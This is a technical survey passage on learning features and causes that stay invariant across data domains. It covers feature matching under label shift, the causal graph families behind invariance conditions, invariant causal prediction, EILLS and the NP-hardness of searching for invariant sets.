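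Matching can fail even when class frequencies are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain. A feature map that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both sets of features uniform between 0 and 1, so they match, but label 1 now lies above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any classifier that is right about a feature value in one domain is then wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.

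This example also shows a gap in the usual argument for matching features, which relies on Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound on target error. Apart from a finite-sample term, the bound is the sum of the source error, a distance between the domains, and the joint error of the best single classifier. Matching features reduces the distance, but here it raises the joint error from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues then trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This agrees with the lower bound, although other kinds of overfitting could produce the same pattern.

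### Matching within each class

Matching P(Φ(X) | Y) avoids the hospital problem, because a feature that perfectly identifies the disease satisfies this condition however common the disease is. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in the source domain. If a classifier gets 10% of each class wrong in the source, the sum is at most 0.2, whereas matching P(Φ(X)) in the hospital example makes it at least 0.4.

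When every domain has labels, the learner can apply any of the three penalties separately to each class. If the target has no labels, the learner must first estimate its class frequencies. Suppose that half the patients at the first hospital are ill, and that a classifier diagnoses the disease in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones there, and in 18% of all patients at the second hospital. If the same rates hold at the second, the share p of ill patients there satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, so p = 0.1. The learner then gives ill patients from the first hospital a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and matches the weighted features to those from the second.

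Tachet des Combes and colleagues solved the same equations for many classes by constrained least squares, and their weighted methods outperformed the originals, most clearly when class frequencies differed greatly. The estimate is somewhat circular because it assumes that P(Φ(X) | Y) already matches across domains, which training is supposed to achieve. Matching the weighted features guarantees a match within each class only under further conditions, for instance if each class occupies its own region of feature space in both domains.

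### From causal graph to condition

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, derive the appropriate condition from what causes the domains to differ. In their model, unknown spurious factors Z, such as the lighting in a photograph, affect X but not Y. A hidden variable U is a common cause of Z and Y, and only the distribution of U changes between domains. The aim is a feature map that depends only on the stable part of X, which is the part that would stay the same if Z changed. Wang and Veitch prove that the possible causal graphs form three families. Every such feature map satisfies the condition for the relevant family.

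| Causal graph | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: Y causes the stable part of X | Diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina | P(Φ(X) \| Y) |
| Confounded outcome: the stable part causes Y, and U also affects Y separately | Predicting whether readers find a product review helpful | P(Φ(X)) |
| Confounded descendant: U affects the stable part, which causes Y | Predicting disease from medical tests | P(Y \| Φ(X)) |

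The retina example comes from a screening system used in eleven clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. Suppose damaged blood vessels are visible in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones at every clinic. A patient with visible damage then has a 75% chance of being ill at a clinic where half the patients are ill, but only a 25% chance where a tenth are. P(Y | Φ(X)) therefore changes even though the disease affects the eye in the same way. According to Wang and Veitch, such changes in class frequency are essentially the only reason a predictor based on the stable part can fail in this family.

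In the review example, people who engage with book reviews may be more upbeat than those who engage with electronics reviews. This affects both the tone of the reviews and how readily readers call them helpful. The stable part of the text does not depend on U, so its distribution stays the same across products. But U also affects the judgement of helpfulness directly, so P(Y | Φ(X)) can differ arbitrarily between kinds of product. Matching P(Φ(X)) therefore gives no general guarantee about prediction, even in this family, the only one for which it is appropriate.

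Medical tests can measure both causes and effects of a disease, and their relation to patient demographics may vary between hospitals. Here the stable part is the direct causes of the disease, Y, so by modularity the chance of disease given those causes is the same at every hospital. This is the only family in which a feature map that isolates the stable part also gives a single predictor that is optimal in every domain.

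The converse of the theorem is false. X2 satisfies the condition on P(Φ(X)), and X1·X2 satisfies the condition on P(Y | Φ(X)), but flipping X2 changes both features. Choosing a condition from the wrong family can increase reliance on spurious factors.

Wang and Veitch show why the graph matters with a version of the two-bit example in which class frequencies vary across domains. X2 agrees with Y 80% to 95% of the time in four training domains and 10% at test, while X1 agrees 75% of the time in every domain. They used IRM, which approximates the condition on P(Y | Φ(X)) by seeking features with the same optimal classifier in every domain. When Y caused both bits, IRM still relied on X2, and the signs of its outputs imply a test accuracy of 42.5%. When they weighted the examples to make both classes equally common in every domain, the predictor used only X1 and reached 75%.

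When X1 caused Y instead, the results were reversed. Unweighted IRM found X1, but weighted IRM output zero for every input. Weighting had made a stable relation vary across domains, so X1 agreed with Y about 61% of the time in two training domains and 72% in the other two. Practitioners often balance classes as a routine step without reporting it, which amounts to assuming that Y causes X.

### Carrying a prediction over to a new domain

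Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, ask when one can calculate P(Y | Φ(X)) for a target domain without data from it. They use a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with extra nodes pointing to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between domains. If conditioning on a set of variables blocks every path from the extra nodes to Y, the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in the domains being compared. A feature map Φ is transportable if P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every target domain consistent with the diagram and the training distributions.

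Even if P(Y | X) never changes, some feature maps are not transportable. Suppose Y = 1 with probability 90% for the input (1, 0) and 20% for (0, 1), and Φ adds the two entries. Both inputs have the feature value 1, so they lie in the same fibre. Given that value, the probability that Y = 1 can be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how common each input is in the target domain. A weighted sum with randomly chosen weights would almost surely give every input its own value. A map that does so is transportable because conditioning on its value is the same as conditioning on X.

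When the diagram is known, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reduce the general problem to one an existing algorithm can handle. They work out which variables the value of Φ determines exactly and which it only constrains. They add the constraint to the diagram as a new variable, then ask whether the training distributions determine the distribution of Y given the known variables and the constraint.

In one of their examples, Φ combines four variables in three formulas, and its value determines X1 and X3 but only the ratio X2/X4. Because of how the mechanisms differ, the first training domain supplies the distribution of Y and X2 given X1 and X3, and the second supplies the distribution of X4 given all the other variables. Together, these distributions give P(Y | Φ(X)) for the target domain. In simulations, the resulting predictor had a lower loss than one based on X1, the best invariant feature.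 ERM did only slightly better than random guessing. A feature whose relation to Y changes across domains can therefore still be useful if we know which mechanisms changed.

Without the diagram, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim need two assumptions. The first is that all domains share a causal graph and that any mechanism that is the same in all the training domains is also the same in the target. The second, r-faithfulness, is that P(Y | Φ(X)) is never the same across training domains by coincidence. Under these assumptions, a feature map Φ is transportable if and only if P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in all the training domains. Invariance is necessary because the target could be identical to any of the training domains, so if P(Y | Φ(X)) differs between two of them, the training domains don't determine what it is in the target.

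The two-bit example violates r-faithfulness, since X1·X2 is uninformative only because X2 is equally reliable for both classes. In a new domain where X2 is almost always +1, the product would nearly always equal X1, and the chance that Y = +1 given a product of +1 would rise from 50% to almost 75%. Data from the two training domains would give no sign of this change.

### What can be tested

With labelled data from several domains, one can test whether a feature map satisfies any of the three conditions in those domains. With unlabelled data from the target domain, one can extend only the test of P(Φ(X)) to that domain. Choosing which condition to impose is harder because it depends on the causal graph, which analysts usually do not know. When classes are balanced, as in the original two-bit example, the data are equally consistent with X1 causing Y and with Y causing X1.

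Differences in class frequency across domains provide some evidence about which distribution should stay the same. When class frequencies change, P(Φ(X) | Y) and P(Y | Φ(X)) cannot both stay the same unless the feature identifies the class perfectly. Suppose the rate of damaged vessels among ill patients is the same at every clinic, as is the rate among healthy patients, but the chance of disease given visible damage varies. This suggests the anti-causal graph. However, this reasoning assumes that the analyst already has a feature from the stable part of the input, and a spurious feature may happen to satisfy either condition in the training domains.

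If all the transformations that preserve the stable part are known, there is no need to choose which distribution should stay the same. Wang and Veitch prove that requiring Φ's output to stay the same under these transformations recovers the best predictor based on the stable part, whichever of the three graphs is correct. They consider it an open question how often real differences between domains leave any stable part to find.

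## Finding the causes among measured variables

The search for an invariant feature map is simplest when the candidate causes are already columns of a table, such as a patient's test results or the activity of each gene in a cell. The feature map then only selects columns, so p variables give 2ᵖ possible maps. To find the direct causes of Y, we look for sets of columns whose relation to Y is the same in every domain.

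### Testing every subset

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, assumes that Y is a function of its direct causes plus noise. The noise must be independent of those causes and have the same distribution in every domain. In the basic version the function is linear. Everything else may change between domains, and the analyst does not need to know which variables changed. The method has three steps:

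1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty one, regress Y on the subset. Test at level α whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in every domain.
2. Output the variables that belong to every subset that passes.
3. For each coefficient, merge the confidence intervals from all the subsets that pass.

A fast version of the first step fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each domain.

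With probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only direct causes of Y. The set of true causes satisfies the hypothesis, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts this set, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the output cannot contain any variable outside it. Errors on other subsets can then remove variables from the output but cannot add a false cause, so the method needs no correction for multiple testing.

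Peters and colleagues applied this to data on 4,739 American pupils, with 13 recorded attributes for each. The target was whether the pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two domains by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Such a split is valid as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of Y. Of the 8,192 subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both are plausible causes, but there is no known answer to check them against.

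### Why the output is often empty

Gu and colleagues give a small system that shows how little the intersection can retain:

- X1, X2 and X4 ← independent noise
- Y ← 2·X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 ← (cY + noise)/√5

All the noise terms are standard normal. The constant c is 1/√3, about 0.58, in the first domain and 1 in the second. X1 and X2 are the causes of Y, X3 is an effect, and X4 is irrelevant. With unlimited data, the regressions have these coefficients:

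| Variables used | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| X3 | 2.58 | 1.92 |
| X1, X3 | 1.20, 1.55 | 0.67, 1.49 |
| X2, X3 | 0.38, 2.42 | 0.17, 1.86 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1.50, 0.75, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.50, 1.12 |

Adding X4 to any row gives X4 a coefficient of 0 and doesn't change the other coefficients. So of the 16 subsets, only the eight without X3 are invariant. The subset containing only X1 is invariant because the omitted X2 is independent of X1 and becomes part of the noise.

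The empty subset also passes, since Y has mean 0 and variance 6 in both domains. The intersection is therefore empty, and invariant causal prediction identifies no causes, however much data is available. The two domains differ only in how Y affects X3, which rules out X3 as a cause but gives no evidence that any other variable is one.

Suppose a third domain raises the variance of X1 from 1 to 4. The variance of Y rises to 18, so the empty subset fails. X2 alone also fails, because its residual now varies more. Every subset that still passes contains X1, so the method outputs X1. It would find X2 only if some domain changed X2 as well.

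Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear Gaussian model, the method finds all the causes if every variable other than Y has a domain in which an intervention shifts it alone. A single extra domain is also enough if it randomly rescales the noise in all those variables. In some graphs, intervening on one well-placed cause is enough. The output can also be empty because two subsets with no variable in common both pass. This happens easily when variables are strongly correlated and samples are small.

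In 100 simulated settings, the method kept its rate of false selections at or below the 5% target, while every competing method reached 40% or more in at least one setting. However, it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings. LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

The method's caution was useful in a test on yeast, with data on 6,170 genes and 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. Peters and colleagues used normal yeast as one domain and deletion strains as the other, and held back the deletions needed to check each prediction. The method reported eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check, and six were correct, whereas random guessing is right about 9% of the time. The top eight pairs from each competing method included at most two correct ones. The method's accuracy depended on a strict requirement that the model fit well.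 With a looser requirement, 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

### Seeking the largest invariant set

In the four-variable system, the causes form the invariant set that predicts Y best. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, turn this into an estimator, known as EILLS. For a vector of coefficients β, let r = Y − βᵀX be the residual. EILLS minimizes

Q(β) = Σₑ (mean of r² in domain e) + γ Σⱼ Σₑ (mean of r·Xⱼ in domain e)²

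where j runs over the variables with non-zero coefficients. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is zero only if, in every domain, the residual is uncorrelated with each selected variable, which means that β is the best linear predictor on those variables in all the domains at once. The constant γ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty is zero at β = 0, but the first term discourages that solution. In the four-variable system, the total squared error over the two domains is 12 with no variables, 10 with X2, 4 with X1 and 2 with both causes. All four fits have zero penalty, so with a large γ EILLS selects the one with the lowest error, which has coefficients of 2 on X1 and 1 on X2. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives coefficients of 1.34, 0.67 and 0.93 on X1, X2 and X3. Its total error is lower, at 1.34, so γ has to be large enough for the penalty on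 this fit to outweigh the difference.

A variable is spurious if its covariance with the noise in Y, averaged over the domains, is not zero. Fan and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a large enough γ, EILLS keeps all the causes and drops all the spurious variables with high probability. The proof assumes an identification condition, that regressing Y on any set containing a spurious variable gives different coefficients in at least two domains. Two domains can be enough, however many variables there are.

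When the domains are too similar, invariant causal prediction can miss causes of Y, while EILLS can include effects of Y. If c had been 1 in both domains of the four-variable system, invariant causal prediction would again return nothing. EILLS would select X1, X2 and X3, because X3 improves the prediction and its coefficient is the same in both domains. According to Gu and colleagues, EILLS with unlimited data keeps every cause, and eliminates a direct effect of Y if the domains differ by a non-degenerate intervention on that effect. EILLS can therefore keep an effect whose mechanism is the same in every domain.

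EILLS checks only linear relations, but the mean of Y given the selected variables is the same in every domain only if the residual is uncorrelated with every function of those variables, including their squares and products. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) extends the idea to nonlinear models by training neural networks against each other. One is trained to predict Y, and the others are trained to find functions of the selected variables that are still correlated with the residual.

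### A cause and an effect that both look invariant

The identification condition covers every set that contains a spurious variable, including sets without any causes. A second system from Gu and colleagues, which they take from Fan and colleagues, shows why this matters:

- X1 ← √0.5 · noise
- Y ← X1 + √0.5 · noise
- X2 ← sY + noise

The noise terms are again standard normal, and s is ½ in the first domain and 2 in the second.

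| Variables used | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X1, X2 | 0.89, 0.22 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The variance of Y is 1, so regressing Y on X2 gives a coefficient of s/(s² + 1), which is the same for s and 1/s. The cause X1 and the effect X2 therefore each look invariant alone, but not together. Gu and colleagues define a maximum invariant set as one whose predictions stay the same when any other invariant set is added to it. The four-variable system has two such sets, {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4}, which give identical predictions, but this system has none. EILLS cannot choose between X1 and X2 either, because both have zero penalty and the same total squared error, 1.

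The residual variance, however, is 0.5 in both domains when the regression uses X1, but falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when it uses X2. Invariant causal prediction compares residual variances and would reject X2, but it would still identify no cause, because the empty set also passes its test. An analyst who assumes that the noise in Y has constant variance can use the difference to tell the cause from the effect. The model of Fan and colleagues lets that variance change between domains, so the data fit either variable as the cause.

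An exact tie occurs only if the two values of s multiply to 1, which would be a coincidence. Gu and colleagues cite a theorem that a maximum invariant set exists with probability 1 when the interventions are drawn at random in a suitable sense. Near-ties are still a practical problem. If s were 1.9 in the second domain, the coefficient on X2 would be 0.412 there and 0.4 in the first. Each domain would need nearly 19,000 observations for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

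Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that the condition also gives little guidance for designing experiments. They study interventions that add disturbances to the variables without changing the equations. For these, they derive a nearly necessary and sufficient condition on the distributions of the measured variables, and show that two domains can meet it regardless of the number of variables. They also found that invariant causal prediction and EILLS took over half an hour with 25 variables, because both search through subsets of the variables.

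### The whole graph from three domains

More recently, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one base domain and two auxiliary domains are enough to recover the causal graph over all the variables, even when the mechanisms are nonlinear. This holds for any number of variables, whereas earlier results for general mechanisms needed more domains as the number of variables grew, or made strong assumptions such as Gaussian noise.

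Their argument is easiest to follow with two variables. Let X1 = S1 and X2 = f(X1, S2), where S1 and S2 are independent noise terms. The function f is the same in all three domains, but the distributions of the noise differ. For auxiliary domain e, let Dₑ be the logarithm of the base density of (X1, X2) minus the logarithm of its density in domain e. Each density is the density of the noise times a factor that depends only on f. The factor cancels in the subtraction, leaving

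Dₑ = aₑ(S1) + bₑ(S2)

where aₑ and bₑ compare the noise densities in the two domains. The derivative of Dₑ with respect to X2 is bₑ′(S2) · ∂S2/∂X2. The second factor can depend on both variables, but it is the same for both auxiliary domains. Dividing the derivative for the first auxiliary domain by that for the second removes it, and leaves b₁′(S2)/b₂′(S2), which is independent of X1. The same ratio for X1 generally involves both noise terms, so it depends on X2. This asymmetry shows that X2 is the effect. The division also explains why the proof needs two auxiliary domains.

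With more variables, a variable's ratio is independent of all the other variables only if that variable causes none of them. The algorithm finds such a variable, puts it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats. Standard methods can then recover the graph from this order. Montagna and Locatello also show that the mechanisms are identifiable up to a relabelling of each noise term's values, which is enough to answer counterfactual questions about individual cases.

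The proof assumes that:

- the graph has no cycles;
- the map from noise terms to observations is smooth and invertible;
- no unmeasured variable is a common cause of the measured ones, and the sampling introduces no selection bias;
- independences in the data reflect the graph and do not arise by coincidence;
- every noise term changes its distribution between domains, in a sufficiently varied way.

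The last assumption fails even in a linear model with Gaussian noise if the domains differ only in the means of the noise terms. Every ratio is then constant, so the ratios can't be used to determine causal direction. Montagna and Locatello show that, for a broad class of models, violations occupy a negligible share of the possible parameters, but shifting only the means is a natural kind of intervention. One can at least tell from the data when some noise terms have not changed.

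The assumption also conflicts with invariant causal prediction, which requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every domain, whereas here that distribution must change. The function that produces Y stays the same, but P(Y | causes of Y) changes, so a predictor that uses the causes found this way may not be invariant in the sense used so far.

Montagna and Locatello tested the algorithm on simulated systems with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per domain. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true causal links with 3 variables and 30% with 20, while the competing methods did no better than a random order. Those methods were designed for data from a single domain, which cannot determine the order in such systems, so outperforming them mainly confirms that the extra domains carry information. Montagna and Locatello present the algorithm as a check on the theory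 and report no tests on real data.

### When Y's own mechanism changes

Suppose that the coefficient of X1 in the four-variable system rises from 2 in the first domain to 3 in the second. The regression on X1 and X2 now differs between domains, and no other subset has both constant coefficients and a constant residual variance. Invariant causal prediction therefore rejects every subset and reports no causes, so its guarantee against false causes still holds. Peters and colleagues show that this is typical. No subset passes if an intervention acts directly on Y and independences do not arise by coincidence.

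EILLS gives a more misleading answer here. The coefficient of Y on X2 alone is still 1 in both domains, so with a large γ EILLS selects X2 and drops X1, the stronger cause. EILLS does, however, allow the variance of the noise in Y to change between domains, as long as the noise has mean zero given the causes. Such a change would make invariant causal prediction reject the true causes.

If only a few domains alter the mechanism of Y, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset of variables when it is invariant in all but V domains, where V is an upper limit on the number affected. The analyst does not need to know which domains these are. With two domains and V = 1, every subset passes, so this method needs more domains.

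### When a cause is unmeasured

An unmeasured cause does no harm if it is independent of the measured causes and has the same distribution in every domain, because it then acts as part of the noise. If X2 were missing from the four-variable table, X1 would still have a coefficient of 2 in both domains. Trouble begins when the distribution of the unmeasured cause changes, or when it also affects a measured cause. The following system, with H unmeasured, is an example of the second kind:

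- X1 ← noise
- X2 ← X1 + H + noise
- Y ← X2 + H + noise

H and all the noise terms have variance 1, except that X1 has variance 4 in the second domain. X2 is the only measured direct cause of Y, but the coefficient of Y on X2 is 1.33 in the first domain and 1.17 in the second, so X2 alone, the correct answer, fails the test. X1 alone passes with a coefficient of 1, and X1 and X2 together pass with coefficients −0.5 and 1.5. Invariant causal prediction therefore outputs X1, which affects Y only through X2. Peters and colleagues prove that, as long as independences do not arise by coincidence, the output in such cases still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y.

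EILLS selects both variables. Its predictions stay accurate in any domain where only the distribution of X1 changes, but its coefficients do not describe the mechanism. Raising X2 by one unit raises Y by 1, yet the fitted coefficient is 1.5 because X2 is also correlated with H. In a new domain where someone sets X2 at random, that correlation disappears and the predictor fails.

Peters and colleagues also describe a weaker test for this situation. It requires only that the residuals have the same distribution in every domain, so they may depend on the selected variables. Regression then no longer gives the right coefficients to test, and the analyst has to search over possible coefficients as well as subsets of variables.

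## Why the exact search is computationally hard

Invariant causal prediction and EILLS both search through subsets of the variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of subsets. This growth alone does not make the problem hard. The number of routes across a road network also grows exponentially, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly. Gu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find invariant sets in every case unless P = NP.

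### Satisfiability and NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. It was unproved when Gu and colleagues wrote in January 2025.

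The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or":

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or d)

Making a true and b false satisfies both clauses, whatever c and d are. In total, 12 of the 16 possible assignments satisfy both clauses. With hundreds of variables, there are too many assignments to try them all, and no known algorithm is fast for every formula.

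A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. 3SAT is NP-hard. We can prove that another problem is NP-hard by reducing 3SAT to it, which means giving a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3SAT formula into an instance of that problem with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for that problem would then let us solve 3SAT in polynomial time, by translating the formula and running the algorithm on the result.

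### From a formula to two domains

Gu and colleagues study a problem whose input is the exact covariances of d variables with one another and with Y in each of two domains, so there is no sampling error. The question is whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both domains. In the four-variable system of the previous section, the answer is yes, because X1 has a coefficient of 2 in both. The difficulty is in finding such a set, since checking a proposed one takes only two regressions.

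The three letters in a clause can take eight combinations of values, and only one makes the clause false. For each clause, the reduction from 3SAT creates seven variables, called options, one for each combination that makes the clause true. It also adds one variable, called the counter, for the whole formula. A formula with k clauses therefore gives 7k + 1 variables, so the formula above, which has two clauses, gives 15.

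In the first domain, all 15 variables are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and have covariance 1 with Y. A regression on any set of them gives every variable a coefficient of 1. The second domain encodes the formula:

- Every variable has variance 75, which is five times the number of variables.
- Two options have covariance 1 if they conflict, meaning that they give some letter different values, and 0 if they don't. Two options for the same clause always conflict.
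- The counter has covariance ½ with every option.
- The covariance with Y is 75½ for each option and 76 for the counter.

A set is invariant only if coefficients of 1 also fit the second domain. Least squares then requires each variable's covariances with the members of the set, including its own variance, to add up to its covariance with Y. This gives two equations:

- For an option: 75 + (number of conflicts within the set) + (½ if the counter is in the set) = 75½
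- For the counter: 75 + ½ × (number of options in the set) = 76

The first equation forces the counter into the set and rules out conflicts. The second then requires the set to contain exactly two options. These must come from different clauses, since options for the same clause conflict. Together they describe an assignment that satisfies both clauses. One invariant set consists of the counter, "a true, b false, c false" and "a true, b false, d true". If we replace the last option with "a false, b false, d true", the sum for each option rises to 76½ and the set is no longer invariant.

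Conversely, every satisfying assignment determines one option per clause. The 12 satisfying assignments therefore correspond to 12 invariant sets among the 32,767 non-empty sets, and an unsatisfiable formula would give none. Writing down the covariances takes little time even for a long formula, so a fast algorithm for detecting invariant sets would also solve 3SAT quickly.

### Conditions that do not make it easier

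The search can be hard even when only one non-empty set is invariant and the data determine the answer, because the reduction preserves the number of solutions. If at most one assignment satisfies the formula, at most one non-empty set is invariant, and the identification condition behind EILLS holds. For example, a formula with seven clauses and one satisfying assignment produces a single invariant set of eight variables among about 10¹⁵ subsets of 50 variables.

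3SAT remains hard even when the formula is guaranteed to have at most one solution. Valiant and Vazirani (1985) showed this by adding random constraints to the formula, each requiring that an even number of variables in a random group of the formula's variables be true. Each constraint removes about half of the satisfying assignments on average, so the right number of constraints has a reasonable chance of leaving exactly one. Ordinary clauses can express these constraints, so the result is still a 3SAT formula. Because the reduction relies on chance, a fast algorithm for the identifiable case would solve every problem in NP quickly with high probability, rather than with certainty.

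The search remains hard even when the covariances are sparse. In the example, the counter is correlated with every option. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that no letter appears more than 15 times, then replace the single counter with a chain of counters, one per clause. Each variable then has non-zero covariance with fewer than 400 others, however long the formula is.

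Some NP-hard problems are hard only when the numbers in them are enormous. Similarly, this search might be hard only when some non-invariant sets are so nearly invariant that no one could distinguish them from invariant sets using a realistic dataset. Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even when the variance of Y is between 1 and 1,000 and the predictions from every non-invariant set vary between domains by a mean squared difference of at least d^(−ε)/1280, where d is the number of variables and ε > 0 is any fixed constant. When ε is small, this minimum difference shrinks slowly as variables are added. They leave open whether the problem would still be hard if it did not shrink at all.

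The problem is still NP-hard when all the variables are Gaussian and invariance also requires the residual variance to match, as in invariant causal prediction. Starting with small sets does not help either, because every invariant set in the construction has k + 1 variables and the smaller sets give no indication of which variables those are.

### Approximate answers and sparse regression

Finding a sufficiently accurate approximation is also hard, although an approximate answer would often be good enough in practice. In the reduction, the coefficients of an invariant set are all 1 and the rest are 0, so an estimate with every coefficient within ½ of the truth reveals the set exactly. Gu and colleagues use this to prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/(20d), where the error is the squared difference in predictions between the estimate and the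 nearest invariant solution, divided by the variance of Y. A more elaborate construction raises this limit to the order of d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

This limit applies even when the covariances are known exactly, so more data cannot remove it. If the sample size grows as a large enough power of d, an exhaustive search becomes accurate, but the guaranteed error of any fast method still shrinks more slowly than every inverse power of d.

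Sparse regression shows how unusual this is. It predicts Y in a single domain from a few of many variables, and finding the best subset under a penalty on its size is also NP-hard. The lasso instead penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes the problem convex and quick to solve. It may choose the wrong variables, but its prediction error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the variables are not too strongly correlated, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best possible rate.

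Within one domain, a wrong variable that is closely correlated with the right one predicts nearly as well. Using the wrong variable can matter much more for invariance, as the swapped option in the example showed. Gu and colleagues conclude that, without prior assumptions, learning causes from several domains is fundamentally harder than learning associations, and that the relaxations used for sparse regression may not work for learning causes.

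### The limits of the theorem

Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorem shows that the search is hard in the worst case, meaning for some pairs of covariance matrices. The pairs used in the proof encode logic puzzles, and nothing in the proof suggests that covariance matrices from hospital data or gene experiments resemble them.

The theorem also applies only to feature maps that select columns of a table. If a feature can be any weighted sum of the variables, the same yes-or-no question is usually easy. For a given choice of weights, let D be the feature's regression coefficient in the first domain minus its coefficient in the second. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of D, so D must equal zero at some point as the weights change continuously from one choice to the other. As long as the two domains' lists of covariances with Y are not proportional, searching a single plane of weights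 is enough to find a feature with the same non-zero coefficient in both. Such a feature may have nothing to do with the causes of Y, and its coefficient would usually differ in a third domain. Finding a useful linear map is therefore a different problem. The theorem does not establish how hard that problem is, or how hard the search is for neural feature maps, whose training is non-convex anyway.

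*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) is relevant to two of these limits. It reduces Planted Clique, the task of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, to recovering an invariant subspace from several domains. The reduction concerns average cases rather than the worst case, and the target is a subspace rather than a set of columns, although the hidden direction is sparse. The hardness result assumes that Planted Clique is hard, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because P ≠ NP is not known to imply it.

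### Faster searches through the subsets

An algorithm that is slow in the worst case may still be fast on most real data. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, keep the exact problem but avoid listing every subset. They score each set of variables by how much its regression coefficients and mean squared error differ between domains. They then treat the choice of set as a series of decisions, 1 to include a variable and 0 to leave it out, and use branch and bound:

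1. Fix some of the decisions and let the others take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex.
2. Solve it. The solution gives a lower bound on the score of every subset that agrees with the fixed decisions.
3. If the bound is worse than the best subset found so far, discard all those subsets at once. Otherwise fix another decision and repeat.

If the search stops early, the distance between the bound and the best subset shows how far that subset could be from the optimum.

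Zhang and colleagues use the score in two ways. To estimate all the causes, they add it to the squared error, much as EILLS adds its penalty. To get a guarantee against false causes, they find, for each variable, the lowest score among all the sets that exclude it. If that score is clearly above zero, every invariant set must contain the variable, so it is a cause. In their simulations, the first method recovered the causes more accurately than earlier methods as the number of variables grew, and the second found more causes while controlling false discoveries. The theorem still applies, so if P ≠ NP, step 3 must discard too few subsets on some inputs to keep the search short.

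A greedy search loses the guarantee of an exact search because it changes the set one variable at a time and never reconsiders a move it has rejected. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) compares such a search with exhaustive invariant causal prediction on simulated systems of four to nine variables, with 600 observations per domain. The exhaustive search's running time roughly doubled with each extra variable, while the greedy search's grew far more slowly. But as variables were added at a fixed sample size, the margin between causes and other variables shrank, and the greedy search was more vulnerable to this.

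### Checking only small sets

Gu and colleagues propose a method of their own, invariance-guided regularization (IGR), which limits the search to sets of at most k variables. It minimizes

½ × (mean squared error over all domains) + γ Σⱼ wₖ(j)·|βⱼ|

To compute the weight wₖ(j), one takes every set of at most k variables that includes variable j and measures how much the best predictions from that set vary between domains. The weight is the smallest of these variations. If j belongs to an invariant set of at most k variables, its weight is zero and j is not penalized. Once the weights are known, the remaining problem is convex, like the lasso.

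In the four-variable system, k = 1 is enough. X1, X2 and X4 each have the same coefficient in both domains when used alone, so their weights are zero. X3, the effect of Y, has a different coefficient in each domain, so its weight is about 0.30. With unlimited data, the fitted coefficient of X4 is always 0, and the others depend on γ as follows:

| γ | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
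| 0.58 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 1.16 or more | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, and the last is the causal model. Intermediate values of γ are also useful, because an effect of Y can still help prediction in a domain that resembles the training domains. Gu and colleagues prove that, for every γ, the solution is the best worst-case predictor over distributions in which each variable's covariance with Y differs from its pooled value by up to γ times the variable's weight. The method therefore guards most against changes in the variables that have already proved unstable.

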